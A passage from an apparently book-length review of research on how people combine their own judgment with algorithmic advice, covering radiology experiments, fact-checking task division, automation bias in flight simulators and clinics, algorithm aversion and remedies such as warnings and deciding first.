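In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which variables the algorithm took into account, an approach they call feature transparency. Prediction error fell by 25 percent, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. A manager who knows that her software uses past sales, price and season can work out that she needs to account for the festival herself.

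This is much less than the explanations that Baum and colleagues wanted for Herbert. The maker of a system nearly always knows this information and could put it on one page. A list of variables can still mislead. If the festival takes place every year, last year's sales already reflect part of it, and a manager who adds the full 80 units counts that part twice.

A third experiment was designed to stop people from averaging. It steered them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, as the manager does in the last row of the table. This reduced error by 34 percent. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports a similar approach with a mathematical model. The employer asks a person how much the algorithm should adjust for information that she has and it does not use, instead of asking for her forecast. The paper proves that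 this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. The manager's example suggests why, since her poor sense of ordinary demand does not affect her answer.

In that model, the algorithm uses the person's answer as an input and makes the final decision. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a related method that Flicker (2025) developed for stock orders. The method corrects managers' forecasts for known biases and turns them into a range of likely demand. In eight experiments, some of which used images or sounds as the private information, it did better than both the managers' own orders and the comparison algorithms. An employer who wants to use what staff know may therefore do better to ask them for it than to let them override the algorithm.

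### Radiologists, X-rays and clinical history

Knowledge of a festival is easy to separate from data on last year's sales, but professionals often use the same evidence as the software. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this overlap with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

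The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with an AI program's predictions added, and with both added. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The program had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history was information that only the radiologist could have. This information can greatly affect the diagnosis. A pale patch on the image may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia a likely explanation, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

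For each condition they looked for, the radiologists gave a probability that the patient had it and said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists could be wrong, but many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition. The main results also held when the researchers constructed the standard in several other ways.

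Some radiologists assessed each patient only once. A group of 33 in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the program and then with it. In these two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the program's prediction.

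Clinical history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4 percent, a small gain that shows the radiologists had useful private information. Seeing the program's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy, although the program was more accurate than 78 percent of them. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since the average gap between their probabilities and the program's shrank by 18 percent.

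Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Predictions close to zero improved the radiologists' performance, while predictions in the middle of the scale worsened it. Seeing the program's output also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident, and usually right, that a condition was absent. About 48 percent of the radiologists did better with the program than without it.

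### Two mistakes in updating

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of the calculation that the nurse made for her confused patient, in which a new fact multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and two weights allow for people who do not do it correctly:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the program's prediction) + *d* × log(own odds)

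For a perfect reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1. She also calculates the likelihood ratio among patients for whom her own evidence is the same, so that she counts only the information the program adds to her own.

The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88) and the program's prediction about a quarter of the weight it should have had (*b* = 0.26). Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 6 multiplied them by only about 1.6.

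The second mistake was to treat the program's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, a more general form of the correlation neglect in the model of information overlap.

The second mistake, ignoring the overlap, explains the harm because it can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. If she only gave the program too little weight, she would adjust her estimate too little but still gain something from every prediction. Suppose a condition affects 20 percent of patients and the program gives one patient a 30 percent chance of having it. The radiologist has already counted the shadow that raised the program's figure, and 30 percent may be low for patients with such a shadow. If so, she should lower her estimate, but she raises it because 30 percent is above 20 percent.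 The data fit this account, since radiologists who saw a figure between 20 and 60 percent raised their probabilities on average, where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

Feature transparency did not prevent the mistake. Before the radiologists began, the researchers told them that the program used only the X-ray, showed them fifty examples of its output and tested their understanding. Knowing which variables a system uses helps a person recognise a fact that only she has, such as the cough, but not how much of what she sees in a shared image the program has also detected. She would need a record of her readings and the program's on the same cases, along with the outcomes, which is the kind of joint data that Peng and colleagues recommended.

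A person may also stop using the private information she has. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports on an experiment in which radiologists again had varied access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without AI, the history improved their assessments most for the patients for whom it was most valuable. When they also saw an AI prediction, the pattern reversed, and they ended up further from a fully informed assessment in those cases. Some of this is rational, because a more precise reading of the image leaves the history less to add, but the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as that would justify. The radiologists were as active as before, but they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the prediction.

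Agarwal and colleagues had found no significant interaction between the program and the history on average. The two results are compatible, because a loss among the few patients whose history matters most can fail to show up in an average over all patients. These are also the patients for whom a hospital most needs a radiologist. A hospital could try withholding the prediction until the radiologist has read the history, but it would need to test whether that helps.

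### Giving each case to the person or the program

If people combine information badly, an employer can divide the work so that they rarely have to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this for radiologists, assuming that their time costs money and the program is free. For each level of the program's prediction, they compared the program alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction. They found that most cases should go to the program alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

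This conclusion depends on the mistakes radiologists make in combining the two sources. If they combined them correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction, so training could change the answer. The conclusion also holds only if the hospital may let a program decide some cases by itself. A hospital that keeps a doctor in every decision for the sake of dignity or responsibility can't use that part of the solution.

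Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a division of this kind on a task with known answers. About 1,500 Americans each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web. The AI model GPT-4o could not, but it supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. When that probability was below about one third or above about 0.7, people who saw it did worse than if they had followed it. When it was 50 percent, which is no better than chance, they were right 62 percent of the time. The researchers used these results to estimate how accurate different arrangements would be.

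| Arrangement | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without seeing the model's probability | 67.3% |
| The model decides every case | 73.3% |
| People decide every case and see the model's probability | 73.5% |
| The model decides the clear cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% |
| The model decides the clear cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

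They then tested the four arrangements that involve people, plus one that showed a simplified signal, on a new group. Each came within 1.6 percentage points of the forecast, and there was no detectable difference between the last two rows. Both the people and the model contributed something, but almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases between them. The table also shows that advice that adds almost nothing in one arrangement can be very useful in another. When a rule requires a person to decide every case, showing her the model's probability adds about six points.

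The two teams disagree about why people give a system too little weight. The radiology results suggest that people underrate the program. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that their participants responded about as strongly to the model as they should have, but greatly overrated their own knowledge; 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Publishing a system's accuracy would address the first fault, while showing people their own mistakes would address the second. A hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, also described in the introduction to the special issue, gives some support to the second remedy. When managers received feedback on how well they had picked workers, the share who handed the decision to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 percent.

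Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated their calculation for a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent some statements to people, but far fewer than before, and it was barely more accurate than leaving every statement to the model.

### When person and system together beat both

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) write that complementarity, in which a person and a system together decide better than either alone, can come from unequal information or unequal ability. To illustrate the role of information, they asked people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model and showed some of them a photograph of the house that the AI did not use. With the photograph, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. This fits the model of overlap, because a photograph has little in common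 with a table of floor areas and postcodes, whereas a radiologist and a program work from the same X-ray.

Such successes were the exception. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with a system's help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better alone and to hurt when the system was. This is bad news for oversight, because employers usually install a system for tasks on which they expect it to do at least as well as their staff. However, comparing the combination with the better of the two is a strict standard, because it may be that nobody knows which is better before a study is done, and an employer who guesses wrong would lose more than by combining them.

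The pooled experiments mostly showed people a system's output and let them decide. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) first divided the cases. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed with it.

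The checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Giving those sentences to people produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

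The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When the screen showed the checker's verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only the checker's search results and quotations, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. People apparently benefited from the checker's research as long as they had to reach the verdict themselves.

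Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for similar gains on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The small model GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions, and a majority vote of people recruited online was right on 49.9 percent. The best method of dividing the questions between the model and the people by confidence got 69.3 percent right. That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

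People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so perfectly dividing the questions between them could have raised accuracy almost nine percentage points above the model's alone. Those questions were hard to identify because the model's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tests it was no help at all. In one of those tests, people noticed manipulation that the model missed, and the model detected technical threats that people missed, but the confidence scores could not be used to tell when one should correct the other.

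Help from the model led people to adopt its good answers but made them little better at rejecting its bad ones. On the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point gain on questions it had answered wrongly was not statistically significant. In another version, the model split each question into parts and passed people the parts where its confidence was lowest. This helped with some long documents and factual searches but not with detecting deception. When a conversation mentioned gardening, for example, people were asked about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the chatbot was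 behaving suspiciously.

Google DeepMind's better result probably reflects easier conditions. Its checker was only 7 points ahead of people, compared with 19 points for GPT-5-mini, and the checker's confidence was a fair guide to when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also used lay people for questions that call for specialists, and experts might have corrected more wrong answers.

Experts, too, can be much less accurate than an automated system. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

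The physicians worked without the system, so the study did not test whether they could oversee it. By the break-even rule, if the system is 83 percent accurate, an overseer must be about five times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one, and she must still find the correct diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one. She might do better than her own score suggests, because recognising a mistake can be easier than making the diagnosis. She might also know a real patient and notice things at the bedside that a simulation leaves out.

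### Stakes, workload and practice

The radiologists' answers in the experiment could not affect the patients' health, because the patients had been diagnosed long before. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the doctors who had first read the scans, so they were probably not careless. But a small bonus does not create the same pressure as the fear of a lawsuit. A doctor who clears a patient whom software has flagged leaves a record that a lawyer can find, which may make her more reluctant to use what she knows.

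The radiologists had no time limit and spent just under three minutes on each patient. On a busy shift, they may use the system's output in place of work that they did in the experiment. Even the fact-checkers, who were paid for correct answers, spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the model rated it certain to be true than when the model rated it 50 percent likely to be true. The experiments on automation bias test how vigilant people remain when wrong advice is rare.

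Experimenters also give participants the private information. The clinical history appeared on the screen, whereas a nurse has to notice that a patient is confused or think to ask his daughter. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, so they could learn how far to trust the model, which Herbert could not do. Overseers at work may therefore have less private information than these participants and fewer chances to learn how useful it is.

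Most of these experiments lasted hours, but an overseer may hold her post for years. Jain and colleagues found that their raters became better at checking facts by themselves with practice. The search results and quotations that had helped them at first no longer did, and the kinds of help that included the checker's opinion became harmful. An employer who chooses a screen design by testing it on new staff may have to choose again once those staff are experienced.

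## Experiments on automation bias, from cockpits to clinics

An overseer can combine her own knowledge with a system's advice only if she has examined the case herself. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the system's output without doing so. It can cause an omission error, in which she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, or a commission error, in which she acts on wrong advice. Much of the early research on both comes from aviation, where pilots increasingly monitored computers that did the flying.

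### A simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the screen had four parts. In the first, students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. The second showed a map and the third showed gauges, and students had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge's pointer entered a red zone. For half of the students, the fourth part contained an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

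The eight flights lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid gave no instruction at six of the events and a wrong one at another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right, so a student could catch all twelve failures by looking at another part of the same screen.

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events, so boredom or a hard task cannot explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

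The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. But the aid alone was right on 88. The students responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events where it failed, and made errors on five of the 88 where it was right. By the break-even rule, adding the students was therefore barely worthwhile, even though they had perfect instruments.

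Excessive faith in the aid does not seem to have caused the students' errors, since they followed it even though they underestimated its reliability. Its announcements and instructions were each about 94 percent reliable, but the students guessed about 82 percent. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors, but this may be because the ones who checked noticed more of its mistakes.

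Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, yet they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An overseer may therefore honestly report having checked an output without having done so.

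### Attention and rare failures

According to Aviation Today, Skitka suggested that automation bias arises because people avoid mental effort, do less when they share a task, and treat a computer as an authority. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave attention the central role. People have a limited amount of it and direct it where they expect it to matter. If an aid monitors the gauges reliably, a pilot who also has to steer looks at them less, and less still as time passes without a problem. When the aid fails, she may not look at the gauge, or she may look at it without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the problem affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

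Eye-tracking supports this account. In a mammography study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 percent when software wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time.

When good software flags nothing on a scan, a radiologist can rationally defer to it somewhat, but if she therefore examines the scan less thoroughly, she has less evidence of her own to weigh against the software's result.

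Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why rare failures are the hardest to catch. Studies of vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. A factory can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

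Bainbridge added that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. It is unclear how human judgment could be good enough to review decisions it was not good enough to make, and she called the operator's task impossible. The students in the flight simulator had an easier task, since a glance at a gauge would have given them the answer, but they still failed at it much of the time. An overseer may therefore miss an error because she can't check the output or because she doesn't check it when she could. Better evidence would help with the first problem, but it would not have helped the students, whose evidence was already perfect.

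### Wrong advice in the clinic

In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias, mostly in clinical decision support. In the studies with data suitable for pooling, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases unaided would be wrong in about 25 if the advice were wrong in all 100. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, considered why the bias also appears when people have only one task. They proposed that the bias depends on how much mental effort it takes to verify the system's output. A pilot with too many gauges and a doctor with one complicated patient may both find checking too demanding.

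Individual experiments have found much larger effects. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 27 radiologists who each rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

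| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on such cases would see little difference between newcomers and veterans. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

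The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so these figures do not show how the radiologists would have performed without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI product was imaginary. A radiologist who has used a real tool for a year may know some of its tendencies, which could help or hurt their judgment.

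*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that the fluent, confident language of AI chatbots makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a related question, whether wrong advice worsens the diagnoses of AI-trained doctors who can choose whether to consult it. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to spot their errors, then diagnosed six cases. Half of the physicians could consult correct suggestions from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The physicians were free to accept, change or reject any suggestion, and the newsletter reports that the training did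 not prevent them from anchoring on confident wrong answers.

These physicians had more preparation than most hospitals give their staff and full authority to disagree, but they did not know which three cases contained the errors.

### Loss of skill

Relying on a system may also make a person worse at the task. Bainbridge pointed out that a skilled operator who spends years watching an automated plant may become an inexperienced one. He loses the fine timing of manual control and is slower to recall knowledge he no longer uses. He also lacks a current picture of the plant, which operators of her day built up by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Yet he is most likely to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned the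 work by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

The best-known medical evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* how often doctors there found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when working without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the software afterwards.

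This result is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study was observational. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a highlight, and so searched less actively when the software was off. A hospital would need to know which it was, since a reminder might restore a habit within a day, while a lost skill would take practice to recover. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where this was unrealistic, giving them simulators. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

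### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Other experiments found that people rejected good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do in their studies, and let them bet on either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. Participants who had watched the model at work were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. After seeing the model make mistakes, people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made similar ones.

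In a second paper, from 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. An employer might therefore let staff override software mainly so that they will accept it, and could limit that power tightly without losing their acceptance. Bainbridge mentions a plant whose operators seem to have wanted more control than this. They switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

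In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical numerical advice and said that it came either from an algorithm or from other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

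The two sets of results are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the model fail, while Logg and colleagues' participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Many people seem to view algorithms favourably at first but quickly stop once they see a mistake. This should worry employers, because an overseer who sees only a system's successes will tend to check too little, and one who has just seen it fail may override it too often.

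*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect on professionals of attributing a mark to a human or an algorithm. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw a student's exercise that had supposedly already been marked 5 out of 10, beside a list of which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so a fair mark was 2. Each teacher was randomly told that the 5 came from a human colleague or from an algorithm, then asked what mark the work deserved.

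In the harsh version, the teachers' marks were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair mark when the 5 came from a colleague, and 0.3 points (22 percent) further away when it came from an algorithm. In the lenient version, the averages were about 1.9 and 1.8 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Teachers were thus more willing to accept a mark that was too low from an algorithm than from a colleague.

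Most of the error had nothing to do with AI, since the teachers also left a large part of a colleague's mistake uncorrected, even though they could deduce the right answer from a list in front of them. If they had seen wrong advice only from a computer, researchers would have attributed all of that deference to automation. To isolate automation bias, researchers need a comparison group that works unaided, as in the flight simulator, or one that gets the same advice from a person.

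The teachers were also sceptical about AI. Their average willingness to let it grade was about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and they rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's. These ratings are hard to reconcile with Goulas and colleagues' view that most of the effect in the harsh version came from teachers seeing the algorithm as more competent. The teachers also gave the ratings after marking, so they may partly have been justifying their marks. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A school could not safely assume that the teachers most eager to use AI would be the best at checking it.

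### One person, both tendencies

Automation bias and algorithm aversion often arise at different points in the same decision. An overseer first decides how closely to look at the case. If she looks and forms an opinion, she then decides how much weight to give the system's. She can trust the system too much at the first step and too little at the second.

The fact-checkers whom Agarwal and colleagues studied spent less time on a statement when the model was confident, yet gave their own knowledge too much weight. A radiologist might likewise trust the software too much and too little on a single shift. She might glance at forty scans that it has passed as normal and miss a small tumour in one of them, then dismiss a correct warning on the next scan because she mistakes a shadow for an old scar. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes how doctors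 may also make both errors by rejecting correct advice that contradicts their first impression and accepting wrong advice that agrees with it.

As with the shop manager's forecasts, telling this radiologist to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would correct one mistake and worsen the other. The hospital would do better to find out in which cases she accepts the software's result without examining the scan herself, and in which she examines the scan but disregards the software.

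### Warnings, training and a second person

In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's group tried several ways of preventing omission and commission errors. Some students flew alone and others flew with a co-pilot, who helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some were told that they could check the instructions, others were told that they must, and a third group learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

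The co-pilot, the word "Verify" and telling students that they must check made no significant difference. Students who had learned about the two errors obeyed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.6 on average compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives a person something to check at a particular moment, while catching an event the aid misses requires watching every gauge as if the aid were not there.

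Adding a co-pilot did not help, which suggests that requiring a second signature may not fix oversight. Both crew members could see the same aid and might have relaxed for the same reason. Berger and colleagues got better results in a simulation where the second person had not seen the advice.

Warnings can still help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified samples with the help of a biased AI. Of those warned about errors, 93 percent later said they had noticed some, compared with 82 percent of the others. The paper concludes that warnings reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias, but both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

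### Explanations

Baum and colleagues hoped that explanations would let Herbert see where he and the hiring software disagreed. An experiment led by Sarah Jabbour (2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a flawed system. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with breathing failure, sometimes with predictions from a systematically biased AI model. They were right about 73 percent of the time without the model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions reduced this to 61.7 percent, or to 63.9 percent when an explanation came with them. The 2.2-point improvement was not statistically significant. An editorial published with the study warned that time pressure in real clinics would probably make such errors worse.

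Explanations seem to work better when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations that made a wrong answer easy to spot reduced overreliance on hard mazes, but made little difference on easy ones, where people could check the answer quickly anyway. This agrees with Lyell and Coiera's proposal about the effort of verification. Highlighting part of an X-ray does not save a doctor much work, because she still has to decide what the highlighted part means. If a hiring tool quoted the line it relied on in April's application, Herbert could check that line in seconds, provided it was what had really driven the score.

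### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people stop looking once they have an answer, a system can withhold its answer until they have given their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two similar ones, which made people either wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants changed meals to reduce their carbohydrate content while an AI suggested which ingredient to replace. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the three designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted some. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which makes it harder for an employer to keep those designs in use.

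Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Requiring an opinion first therefore reduces automation bias partly by making people more averse to the AI's advice. It suits tasks in which the overseer is about as good as the system and her opinion is largely independent of the system's. If the system is much better than she is, she will reject more good advice than bad.

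A clinician's first opinion is worth recording even if she later changes it, because without that record a hospital cannot tell whether she agreed with the automated system or deferred to it.

### Confidence displays

Showing overseers a model's confidence in each prediction could direct their attention to the cases that need it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that this information helped people match their trust to the model's reliability in each case, but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. Participants had little knowledge that the model lacked, so knowing when to doubt it was of little help.

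The display also directs attention away from confident answers. This does little harm as long as those answers are nearly always right. But when a system is confidently wrong, its errors are among the answers the overseer has stopped checking, and the models that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested were about as confident when wrong as when right. An employer should therefore compare the system's confidence with its actual errors before showing that confidence to overseers.

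### Planted errors

Some organisations keep people alert by planting problems for them to find. Airport scanners, for instance, insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught them. She therefore sees weapons more often and gets feedback that real smuggling rarely provides.

An overseer of software has to find the software's errors. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Planted errors could push overseers from automation bias into the aversion to algorithms that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. A hospital would also have to ensure that no planted error reached a patient.

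In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. But this did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis, and some followed it even after looking at the evidence that contradicted it.

### Accountability

The evidence is mixed on whether overseers check more when they have to answer for their decisions. Mosier and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link afterwards, and it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may do both. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), however, found that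 students made fewer errors when they were made accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

Professional pilots already risk their licences and their lives, so being told by a researcher that they would be held accountable may have added little. The same may be true of judges and doctors. It also matters which decisions people must justify. If they have to explain only their overrides, they have an incentive to accept the system's recommendations.

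### When wrong advice is rare

Experimenters make wrong advice common so that they have enough cases to measure its effect. The aid in the flight task failed at 12 of 100 events, and Dratsch and colleagues' suggestions were wrong for 30 percent of the mammograms after the first ten. A hospital would probably not buy software that bad, so the experiments exaggerate the average harm from automation bias. Compared with having no aid, students in the flight task responded correctly 13 percentage points more often when the aid was right and about 51 points less often when it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed at more than about one event in five. If it failed at only one event in 100, students would respond correctly to about 12 more of the 100 events with it than without it, even if they didn't catch the failure.

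In that case, though, the overseer would not protect anyone from the failures that remain, and she may have been employed to do that. The experiments probably overstate how many rare errors people catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in simulated luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30 percent when one bag in 100 did. Veteran radiologists correctly rated 45.5 percent of the mammograms with wrong suggestions in an experiment where such suggestions were common, and they might do worse in a clinic where they were rare. However, concern for a real patient, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, might help them catch more errors.

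A hospital would struggle to measure automation bias from its own records. Suppose its software is wrong about one scan in 100 and a radiologist reads 50 scans a day. She would need 24 working days to see 12 wrong suggestions, the number Dratsch and colleagues showed each reader in a single experiment. The hospital would then have to identify those 12 among her 1,200 scans. If she and the software both miss a cancer that comes to light only two years later, the records will list their matching readings as correct until then.

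## Overrides in courts, child protection and companies: field data

A court may never learn whether an override was right, whereas a missed cancer may come to light years later. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether he would have turned up for his court date. Researchers who study overrides in practice therefore have to estimate what would have happened if the decision had been different.

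### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

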